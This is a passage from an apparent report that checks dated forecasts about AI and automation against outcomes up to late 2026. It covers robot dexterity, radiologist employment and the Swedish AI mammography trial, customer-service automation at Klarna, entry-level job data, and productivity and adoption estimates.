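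Machines also have physical advantages in a race. Honor's engineers gave the robot legs about 95 cm long and a powerful liquid-cooling system, PBS reports. A race rewards power and endurance more than judgement, whereas bigger motors would not help a robot find the corner of a crumpled shirt.

Moravec's paradox is a useful warning against assuming that a chore is simple because a child can do it, but it is a poor guide to when robots will manage the chore. People also tend to remember the cases that fit the paradox and forget the tasks that are easy, or hard, for both people and machines. How easily a robot can practise a task and score its own attempts explains the gap between robots' progress on running and on laundry better than the age of the human skill does.

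### Brooks and the case for touch

Rodney Brooks, the best-known sceptic about humanoid robots, predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". His forecasts about driverless taxis were mostly more accurate than the industry's. He built his first humanoid at MIT in the 1990s, and his former company delivered thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies to factories.

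Brooks argues that developers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. Human hands contain about 17,000 touch sensors, and people constantly adjust their grip in response to them. Teleoperation and video mostly record how a hand looks and moves, with little or nothing about what it feels. A model trained on such data learns to imitate a skilled hand's positions but not the forces its skill depends on. He thinks current training methods treat a robot like a video game character, with no weight or momentum. He also suggests, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

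Brooks expects more gains from special-purpose hands than from copies of the human hand. His favourite example is the suction gripper, which has become much better at picking goods from jumbled piles, while robot fingers have improved slowly. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so the software only has to choose where to place it, and cameras are enough for that.

Robot-learning researchers reply, with good reason, that the existing equipment is good enough and that robots need better software. A person teleoperating a robot with two simple grippers can cook a meal or fold a shirt using only camera views, with no sense of touch. Cameras on the wrists can also replace some of the missing touch by showing cloth stretching or a cup starting to tilt. The 97% for setting a table came from a robot of this general kind. Others accept part of Brooks's point and are adding touch sensors,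 as 1X has done.

The reply proves that robots can finish many chores without touch, but not that they can do so at a reasonable speed. A person was already controlling NEO when it took five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher, so better software of the same kind might not have made it much faster. Similarly, in an experiment that Brooks cites, a woman with numbed fingertips could still pick up a match and light it, but she took roughly four times as long. Such slowness may not matter for a robot working overnight, but it could decide whether robots meet the laundry milestone, which requires the speed of a shop worker.

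Parts of the case Brooks made in January 2026 are now out of date. He complained that humanoid companies had shown no videos of skilled work with several fingers, and six months later 1X published some. He wrote that batteries lasted minutes, while 1X now claims about four hours for NEO. He dismissed dancing and somersaulting robots as performances rehearsed for one particular floor. A robot that steers itself through 21 km of streets is harder to dismiss, though the organisers had cleared the course of obstacles. His complaint that home robots depend on remote operators was still valid in October.

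Both sides have money at stake. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and his opponents have raised large sums on the promise of general-purpose ones. In September 2025 Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave a median estimate of five years for a robot that could run a household by itself. That would be 2030, so it is too early to grade his forecast.

Brooks has not said what would count as better than "pathetic," so that prediction will be hard to grade at any date. His 2018 predictions are easier to check. He said that before 2030 nobody would sell a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and that dexterous hands would not be generally available. NEO is the product most likely to prove him wrong early, and its first buyers will soon know how much of the work it does without a remote operator.

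## The predicted replacement of radiologists

Radiology looked like one of the first professions that AI would take over, because a program can read a scan from the image file alone, without any need for robotics. Both dates in Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast have passed. AI reads some kinds of image as well as specialists do, but there are more radiologists than in 2016 and hospitals still want more.

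### The forecast and its restatement

At a conference on the business of machine learning, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Data Skeptic, a podcast site, quotes him as saying "People should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He added that "it might be ten years". The five-year deadline passed in late 2021. *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a forum discussion, gives November 2026 as the end of the ten-year deadline.

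The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training people. The advice also assumed, among other things, that AI could do the rest of the job and that hospitals would not order more scans. It was risky because training a radiologist takes nearly six years on average in the UK. A country that stopped in 2016 would have run out of new specialists in about 2022, whether or not the software was ready.

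In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. His new forecast was much weaker than the original. He now expected radiologists to remain and to interpret most medical images together with AI, which would make them far more efficient.

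### What happened to the jobs

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Most of that growth only matched population growth. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026) reports a rise from 11.1 to 11.5 radiologists per 100,000 people between 2010 and 2022. The best British figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS) answered.

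| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years | Consultants up 4.3% in 2025, and 3.9% a year since 2020 |
| Training | 1,478 places in 2026, up 5% in a year | 11 applications per place in 2025, up from 4 in 2013 |
| Shortage | Record vacancy rates in 2025 | 32% fewer consultants than needed |

The American training figure is from Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), which also reports fewer applicants than the year before. One year's decline is not enough to show that AI is discouraging students.

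Pay is a better measure of demand for radiologists than headcount, because the number of training places limits how fast headcount can grow. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that the average American radiologist earned $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over the same period, so real pay rose by about 9%, which is a healthy gain but does not suggest a boom in demand.

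The British shortage figure is the College's estimate of how many more consultants the country needs for safe care, and the College campaigns for more radiologists. It is not a count of vacant posts, and 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025 because their hospitals were short of money. The NHS's spending is harder to dispute. It paid £362 million that year for outside companies, extra shifts and temporary staff to read the scans its own radiologists could not get to, more than twice the 2021 figure.

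### Why accurate software replaced so little work

In 2017, a year after Hinton spoke, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. According to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), 25 AI products for radiology were on the market in 2016, and American regulators approved 253 in a single recent year.

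Most of these products detect one finding in one type of image. A chest scan might show a lung nodule, a broken rib or hardened arteries, and a radiologist would need a separate model for each. About 60% of the models are designed to detect stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of American scans. Developers need many labelled examples to train a model, so rarer conditions get little attention.

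Accuracy also tends to fall when a hospital installs a model trained elsewhere. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points. Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and record-keeping. Training images tend to be clear, with an undisputed diagnosis, so models are less well trained for blurred or borderline cases. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they create bright streaks.

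A tool that does well in controlled tests can still fail in a clinic, as happened with an earlier generation of software. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, partly because Medicare, the government insurer, paid them $7 extra when they did. In a study of 43 clinics, those using the software carried out 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films unaided found 68%. Many of those who saw the prompts seemed to treat the absence of one as reassurance. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

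Today's software is better, but a radiologist who must check its output may save no time. In the British census, 58% of departments were using AI to help interpret images. Of those, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and most of the rest noticed no change. One radiologist said that AI slowed down reports on stroke patients, because it was often wrong and the report then had to explain why. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, makes the same point about tools that detect abnormalities or sort the queue, because somebody has to work out which detections are false.

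Law and insurance keep doctors involved in reading scans. In the United States, the maker of an assistive tool only has to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. Software that works without a doctor must also recognise and refuse any image it cannot handle, since a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anybody noticed. Malpractice insurers share this concern, and many now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. One has a clause named "Absolute AI Exclusion".

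These rules are difficult to separate from the technical limits. If the law were the only obstacle, assistive tools should already be saving radiologists a lot of time, and in Britain they mostly aren't. But requiring a doctor to read every scan also keeps the savings small, however good the software becomes.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' work comes from a breast screening trial in south-west Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice there. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it (Lund University, 2026). The software also marked suspicious areas.

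*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44.2%. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined whether AI-supported screening would miss more dangerous cancers than screening without AI. It compared rates of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The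 researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase below 20%, so AI-supported screening narrowly met their standard.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a significant difference. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. But the gain in detection probably overstates the benefit to patients. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers must have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. Finding those early may still help, but some might never have done any harm.

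At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and AJMC (2026) reports that the trial's lead author did not think the results supported replacing staff.

### How much time AI could save

How much AI reduces a radiologist's workload depends on the share of the week spent reading scans. If that share is r and AI cuts reading time by a fraction c, total work falls by rc, to 1 − rc of its former level. The number of scans can then grow by a fraction 1/(1 − rc) − 1 before radiologists are as busy as they were, provided that their other work grows in proportion to the scans.

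Estimates of the share of radiologists' time spent reading images vary widely. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) describes a 2012 study in which researchers in Vancouver had an observer follow 14 radiologists at three hospitals for about 154 hours. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. The rest included supervising scans, carrying out procedures, teaching and advising other doctors. They were interrupted six times an hour on average. The British census figure for reading is 48%. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) uses 66.7%, a figure that includes performing procedures, and also tests 80% because the underlying studies lean towards teaching hospitals.

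The table applies the Swedish reduction of 44.2% to each estimate. The last column assumes that complex scans grow by 5.9% a year, as they did in the UK from 2020 to 2025, and that nobody hires more radiologists.

| Share of time spent reading | Total time saved | Growth in scans that would absorb it | Years of growth at the UK rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.4% (Vancouver) | 16% | 19% | 3.1 |
| 48% (UK census) | 21% | 27% | 4.2 |
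| 66.7% (Langlotz) | 29% | 42% | 6.1 |
| 80% (Langlotz's alternative) | 35% | 55% | 7.6 |

On the census figure, if AI had cut all scan reading in Britain by 44.2% in 2020, growth in the number of scans would have offset the whole saving by about 2024. The same cut today would not end the shortage. The College's figures imply that the country needs about 7,200 consultants and has about 4,900. Reducing the work by 21% would lower the need to about 5,700, still about 800 more than the country has.

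These savings also overstate what AI would save in radiology generally. Screening mammograms are a favourable case because the views are standard, there is one main question to answer, and nearly all the women are healthy. Most importantly, Sweden uses two readers per mammogram, and almost all of the reduction came from removing the second. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the Swedish method would not remove any readings there. The 44.2% also measures readings rather than hours, and the second readings that AI removed were of low-risk mammograms, which were probably quick to read.

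Langlotz built a fuller model, covering 15 uses of AI, that projects a 33% cut in radiologists' hours within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the reduction comes from software that drafts reports and from letting AI clear normal X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist. He had to estimate many of the inputs from his own experience, and he regards the results as the upper end of what is likely.

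He also expects growing scan volumes to more than offset the cut, but his own figures leave that in doubt. Offsetting a 33% cut would take 49% more work in five years. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, or grew about 41% every five years. If that growth continued and all his savings arrived on time, the same number of radiologists would have slightly less to do.

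Past efficiency gains led to more scanning. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Americans' use of imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as quicker results made doctors more willing to order scans. But such growth may not continue. Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage* cites a projection that American imaging will grow by only 17 to 27% by 2055 if each person has as many scans as now. At that pace, the savings in the table would take decades to absorb.

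### General models and scans that AI reads alone

General-purpose AI models could overcome the narrowness of today's tools because a single model can describe anything it detects in any image. In 2025 they were still well behind specialists. Radiology's Last Exam, a test published that September, used 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. In November Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, higher than the trainees. Models have improved greatly in the year since, so the best ones would probably score far higher now. Scores on hard cases are also a poor guide to how often a model would miss something in routine work, where most scans are normal.

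Software already works without a doctor in a few narrow areas. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for a program that reports healthy chest X-rays by itself and leaves the others to radiologists. Outside radiology, American regulators have cleared IDx-DR, which replaces an eye specialist's reading of retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. It may examine only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, it has to reject poor photographs, and its maker compensates clinics for the software's mistakes.

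AI may be able to do much more. Langlotz cites studies in which AI could safely have cleared as many as half of screening mammograms and 40% of outpatient X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes an earlier Swedish study in which AI alone did as well as two radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that AI is not ready to do so on any meaningful scale. Hospital leaders who agree with Katz point to lower costs and to AI's results in screening mammography, which is a favourable case for AI.

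### Wrong about jobs, or early about capability

Hinton's statement was wrong about jobs at both dates. The number of radiologists grew, their real pay rose a little, and hospitals spent more on reading scans. The shortage would now be far worse if medical schools and hospitals had taken his advice to stop training radiologists.

He defends the prediction by saying he was talking about reading images, and on screening mammograms he was roughly right. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from European breast-imaging specialists, cites a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on test sets. In ordinary screening, where cancers are rare, AI did about as well as people. But he did not limit his claim to breast screening, and by November 2026 nobody had shown that AI reads the full range of scans better than radiologists do. That broader milestone is unmet, with a slip ratio of at least 2 on the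 five-year date and just over 1 on the ten-year date.

"Right but early" is still a reasonable description of the prediction's direction, especially given how fast general models are improving. The past decade is also weak evidence that radiologists' jobs are safe, because the software tested in that time assisted doctors. If AI read every scan alone, radiologists would spend no time reading. One who now spends 36.4% of the week reading would need 57% more scans to stay as busy, but one who spends 80% would need five times as many. In Britain, 654 consultants already work mainly for companies that read scans remotely, more than double the number five years ago. Their jobs would be the first at risk because they consist largely of reading.

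## Other professions expected to be automated

Executives and researchers have also predicted when AI would replace customer service staff, programmers and legal assistants. None of these occupations had disappeared by December 2026. Customer service employment is falling, but more slowly than forecast. Young people are finding it harder to start careers in many of the occupations most exposed to AI.

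### Customer service

In April 2024, K Krithivasan, head of the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services, said that AI could leave a "minimal" need for call centres within as little as a year, according to the Australian Financial Review's *AI could kill call centres, says boss of Tata IT business* (2024). That did not happen. Storyboard18 reports that he has since made the much milder forecast that AI will change the nature of work without undermining outsourcing.

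In *Customer Service and Support Leaders Should Assess Generative AI Technology Options* (2023), the technology research and advisory firm Gartner predicted that generative AI would reduce the number of customer service agents by 20 to 30% by 2026. The firm expected AI to handle simple requests and leave those that need judgement to people.

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to official figures reported by the Daily Herald. It had fallen by a similar amount the year before, from about 2.86 million in May 2023, so the two-year decline was about 9%. At the same pace, the decline would reach about 16% by the end of 2026, not far below Gartner's range. Some of it would have happened without AI, because companies were already moving this work abroad and onto websites.

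Gartner's own later surveys suggest that AI caused only part of it. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October, and only 20% had cut agents because of AI. Even if each of them had cut half their agents, the total would have fallen by only about 10%, assuming teams of similar size. Cuts have since become more common. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI, and that 63% were letting their teams shrink as people left.

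Agents' median pay was $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That was about 4.6% more than a year earlier, while prices had risen by about 2.4%. This does not prove that demand for agents is strong, because the median can also rise when companies stop hiring beginners.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projection already looks too optimistic. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that the occupation will lose 141,800 jobs between 2025 and 2035, only slightly more than it lost in the year to May 2025.

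### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known attempt to replace customer service staff with AI. Fortune (2024) reported the company's claim that its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected to gain $40 million.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". It began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. The new scheme started with two freelance agents (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*), though many reports treated it as a retreat from AI. Klarna still was not replacing employees who left other jobs. The tech writer Gergely Orosz, who had tested the chatbot in 2024, found that it recited company documents accurately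 and then quickly passed him to a person.

According to OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski later said that the chatbot was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, work that previously took about 800 people. That is roughly one errand every six minutes for each person, so most of them must be simple. The number of agents replaced is Klarna's own estimate, which outsiders cannot check.

Klarna also reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 while its revenue had grown by 104%. The fall in headcount is a poor measure of what the chatbot can do, because Klarna buys much of its customer service from outside companies, whose staff are not in its headcount, and it stopped replacing leavers in most departments. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs. About 20% of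 employees leave each year, so Klarna could fall below 2,000 in two years by hiring nobody, or by 2030 while replacing about half of those who leave.

Salesforce made a deeper cut, reducing its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and Marc Benioff credited its AI agents, Customer Experience Dive reports. Salesforce sells those agents to other companies, so Benioff had a reason to credit them. Even so, a 44% cut is hard to explain if the agents could do little of the work.

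### Automating tasks and automating jobs

An occupation consists of several tasks. A customer service agent answers routine questions, but also calms angry customers, spots fraud and decides when to make an exception. If routine questions fill 60% of the working day and AI takes them over, a company with the same number of customers needs only 40% as many agents. The occupation still exists, but the remaining work is harder. Similarly, reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

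Employment also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose 100 translators each translate 10 pages a day, and AI lets them translate 20. If the price of a page falls to a fraction r of its old level, demand is multiplied by r^(−ε), where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly customers respond to a change in price.

| Elasticity | Translators needed if the price falls by half | Translators needed if it falls by a quarter |
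|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 | 67 |
| 2 | 200 | 89 |

With an elasticity of 2, halving the price quadruples demand from 1,000 pages a day to 4,000, which takes 200 translators. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand rises by only 41%, and 29 of the original 100 translators lose their jobs. The last column is often more realistic, because wages are only part of the cost and companies may keep some of the saving as profit. Employment would then rise only if the elasticity were above 2.4.

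Lower prices probably do little to increase demand for customer service, since customers don't need more refunds when refunds become cheaper to process. They may increase demand for software much more, because most companies want more programs than they can afford. The Bureau of Labor Statistics rates both customer service representatives and web developers as very highly exposed to AI. It projects that customer service jobs will fall 5% by 2035 while web developer jobs grow nearly 4%, TechInformed reports.

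Karger, Kuusela and colleagues note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that standard economic models do not determine whether rapid automation raises or lowers employment in the short run. But once AI can do every task in a job more cheaply than a person, extra demand no longer creates work for people, however elastic demand is.

### Programmers, translators and legal staff

In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, predicted that most of India's outsourced programmers would lose their jobs within a year or two. India's technology trade association estimated that the industry employed about 5.8 million people by early 2025, more than when he made the prediction. That total includes staff who aren't programmers, but it is unlikely to have grown if most of the programmers had lost their jobs. The forecast failed even though AI was becoming very good at programming.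 AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still decide what to build and check the results.

In the clearest dated forecast about translation, researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to translate as well as an untrained bilingual by about 2024, and it does. Professional translators have lost work but have not been replaced outright. Many now correct machine translations, often for less money per word. The economists Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that machine translation had prevented about 28,000 American translation jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023, mostly before ChatGPT existed. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said that generative AI had already cost them work. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

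Frey also co-wrote the best-known forecast about paralegals, who assist lawyers with research and documents. In 2013 he and Michael Osborne gave paralegals a 94% chance of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two, compared with 3.5% for lawyers. The number of paralegals employed in America instead rose by about a third, from roughly 277,000 in 2012 to 366,000 in 2023. The second decade ends in 2033, and AI is now far better at legal work. It can search case law, summarise evidence and draft contracts, but it sometimes invents cases, and courts have fined lawyers who cited them. The lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it, so someone still has to check the AI's work. Firms that charge by the hour also have less reason to work faster.

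### Fewer jobs for beginners

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compares the groups' employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

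Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. The AI Forecast Ledger's headline that entry-level employment is "down 19%" is misleading, because employment in the exposed occupations actually fell by about 11%.

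Young workers' employment fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment did not fall in the same way where people use Claude more as an assistant.

The gap is serious for new graduates but small for the workforce as a whole. About 57% of the young workers were in exposed occupations, so the 21-percentage-point difference amounts to about 12% of the age group's jobs. The age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so this is less than 1.2% of all jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

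A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), tested whether the employers adopting AI were the ones cutting jobs. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, across 11 occupations including customer support, software development and law, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. It then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, with effects larger than 2% ruled out, and no single occupation showed a significant effect. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

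Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers' jobs more than others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American gap, but it is dated. The records end in December 2024, before agents could do long programming tasks, and the American gap has widened since. Comparing workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not can also miss effects on both. A firm that does not use AI may stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken its customers.

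Other studies have mostly found the same pattern, but their explanations for it differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite US government records with similar differences by age and industry. They also cite a California study that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates, though they found no such rise among young workers in their own data. Karger and colleagues mention another study in which employment grew more slowly in highly exposed sectors than elsewhere, but wages did not fall.

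### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. To test whether this explained the slower growth in young workers' employment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms they could follow from 2018. Young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduced the gap only to 17.8 points, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

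Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and their later cutbacks cannot fully explain the gap, which remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. By November 2022, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline was more than a correction of pandemic hiring.

The timing still makes it hard to blame AI alone. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, cites other research that found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year, so something else must have caused any earlier decline.

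Education is the most serious rival explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halves the gap, from 17.9 points to 9.1. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points, a gap that could be due to chance. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

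The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and the sample contains too many large firms to represent the whole economy. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the 19% figure likely overstates its effect.

### Overdue forecasts and open ones

| Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Krithivasan, 2024: minimal need for call centres | As early as April 2025 | Did not happen |
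| Mostaque, 2023: most of India's outsourced programmers lose their jobs | Mid-2025 | Did not happen |
| Gartner, 2023: 20–30% fewer customer service agents | 2026 | Partial: down about 9% in the US by May 2025 |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: paralegals automatable | 2023 to 2033 | Earlier date missed, later date open |
| Gartner, 2026: half the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire | 2027 | Open |
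| Gartner, 2025: no Fortune 500 company will have eliminated human customer service | 2028 | Open |
| Siemiatkowski, 2026: fewer than 2,000 employees at Klarna | 2030 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |

The most important open forecast is Dario Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Losses had not come close to that scale by May 2026, but the forecast is not overdue until May 2030. Even then it will be hard to judge wrong, because he said only that this could happen.

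In the payroll data, employment among young workers in exposed occupations, roughly the group Amodei meant, fell by about 3% a year between November 2022 and June 2026. It would have to fall by about 14% a year from then on to reach half its 2022 level by May 2030. The decline could accelerate that much if agents become reliable enough to work unsupervised, which they were not when most of these data were collected.

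Most experts expect much smaller job losses than Amodei does, even if AI improves very quickly. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters to imagine that by 2030 AI could outperform all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. In that scenario, the experts expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. They disagreed more about how such AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

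## Generative AI's effect on companies and productivity

Soon after ChatGPT came out, banks and consultancies began estimating how much generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code) would add to companies' output. Their biggest estimates cover ten years or more, so they are not due yet. The forecasts that have come due were mostly about how many companies would use the technology, and they were roughly right. As of December 2026, most companies had still not reported a gain in productivity.

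### The forecasts and their dates

Some forecasts concern labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Others concern total factor productivity (TFP), which rises only when an economy produces more from the same labour and equipment.

| Forecast | Prediction | Horizon | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | Labour productivity growth 1.5 percentage points a year higher | Ten years from widespread adoption | Not due |
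| McKinsey, June 2023 | Labour productivity growth 0.1 to 0.6 points a year higher | 2040 | Not due |
| Gartner, October 2023 | More than 80% of enterprises have used generative AI | 2026 | Probably met |
| Gartner, July 2024 | At least 30% of generative AI projects dropped after a proof of concept | End of 2025 | Probably met |
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP up by no more than 0.66% in total | About 2034 | Not due |

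McKinsey's best-known estimate is that 63 uses of generative AI could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year if companies adopted them. The table omits it because McKinsey didn't specify when this would happen. Goldman Sachs said later in 2023 that it expected AI to begin having a measurable effect on American growth in 2027.

Under Goldman's forecast, output per hour would be about 16% higher after ten years. Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, reached his much lower figure by multiplying three numbers. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI on only 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. On those tasks, AI would save about 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs, because labour makes up a little over half of costs. A 14.4% saving on 4.6% of the work gives a gain of 0.66%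 over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year.

All three inputs are open to dispute. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% comes from experiments with the models of 2022 and 2023. If companies could profitably use AI on all of the affected work, the gain would be 2.9%, and if the cost saving also doubled, it would be 5.7%. That is still far below Goldman's figure, and the difference between TFP and labour productivity explains only part of the gap. For the gain to get close to 16%, AI would have to affect much more than a fifth of all work.

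Karger and colleagues list several estimates in between, including one of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year for TFP. Agents can now do many tasks that the models of 2023 could not, so Acemoglu's inputs are probably too low. His arithmetic is still a useful check on bigger forecasts, because even a large saving on a small share of the work is a small saving overall. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Acemoglu's view with that of the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects AI to create the potential for "massive productivity gains".

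Most forecasters did not expect a large economic effect by now. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median forecast in every group, including the general public, was for annual American economic growth of 2.5% in 2030. Official and private forecasters typically expected 2.0%. The economists saw, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but they expected slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure to limit its effect on growth.

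### How many companies use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that share rose to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%.

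Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, but a new survey question accounts for much of the rise. Joining the series from the old and new questions therefore shows a surge in adoption that did not happen.

Under the new question, adoption has grown steadily, from 17.3% of firms in November 2025 to 25.0% a year later, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence". The share dipped by 0.4 points and then recovered, so the new name seems to have made little difference. If adoption keeps growing at the past year's pace, half of American firms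 will be using AI in late 2029.

Companies predicted their own adoption well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the Bureau's data from around the start of the year, found that 18% of firms were using AI and 22% expected to use it within six months. By July the actual share was between 21.5% and 21.8%.

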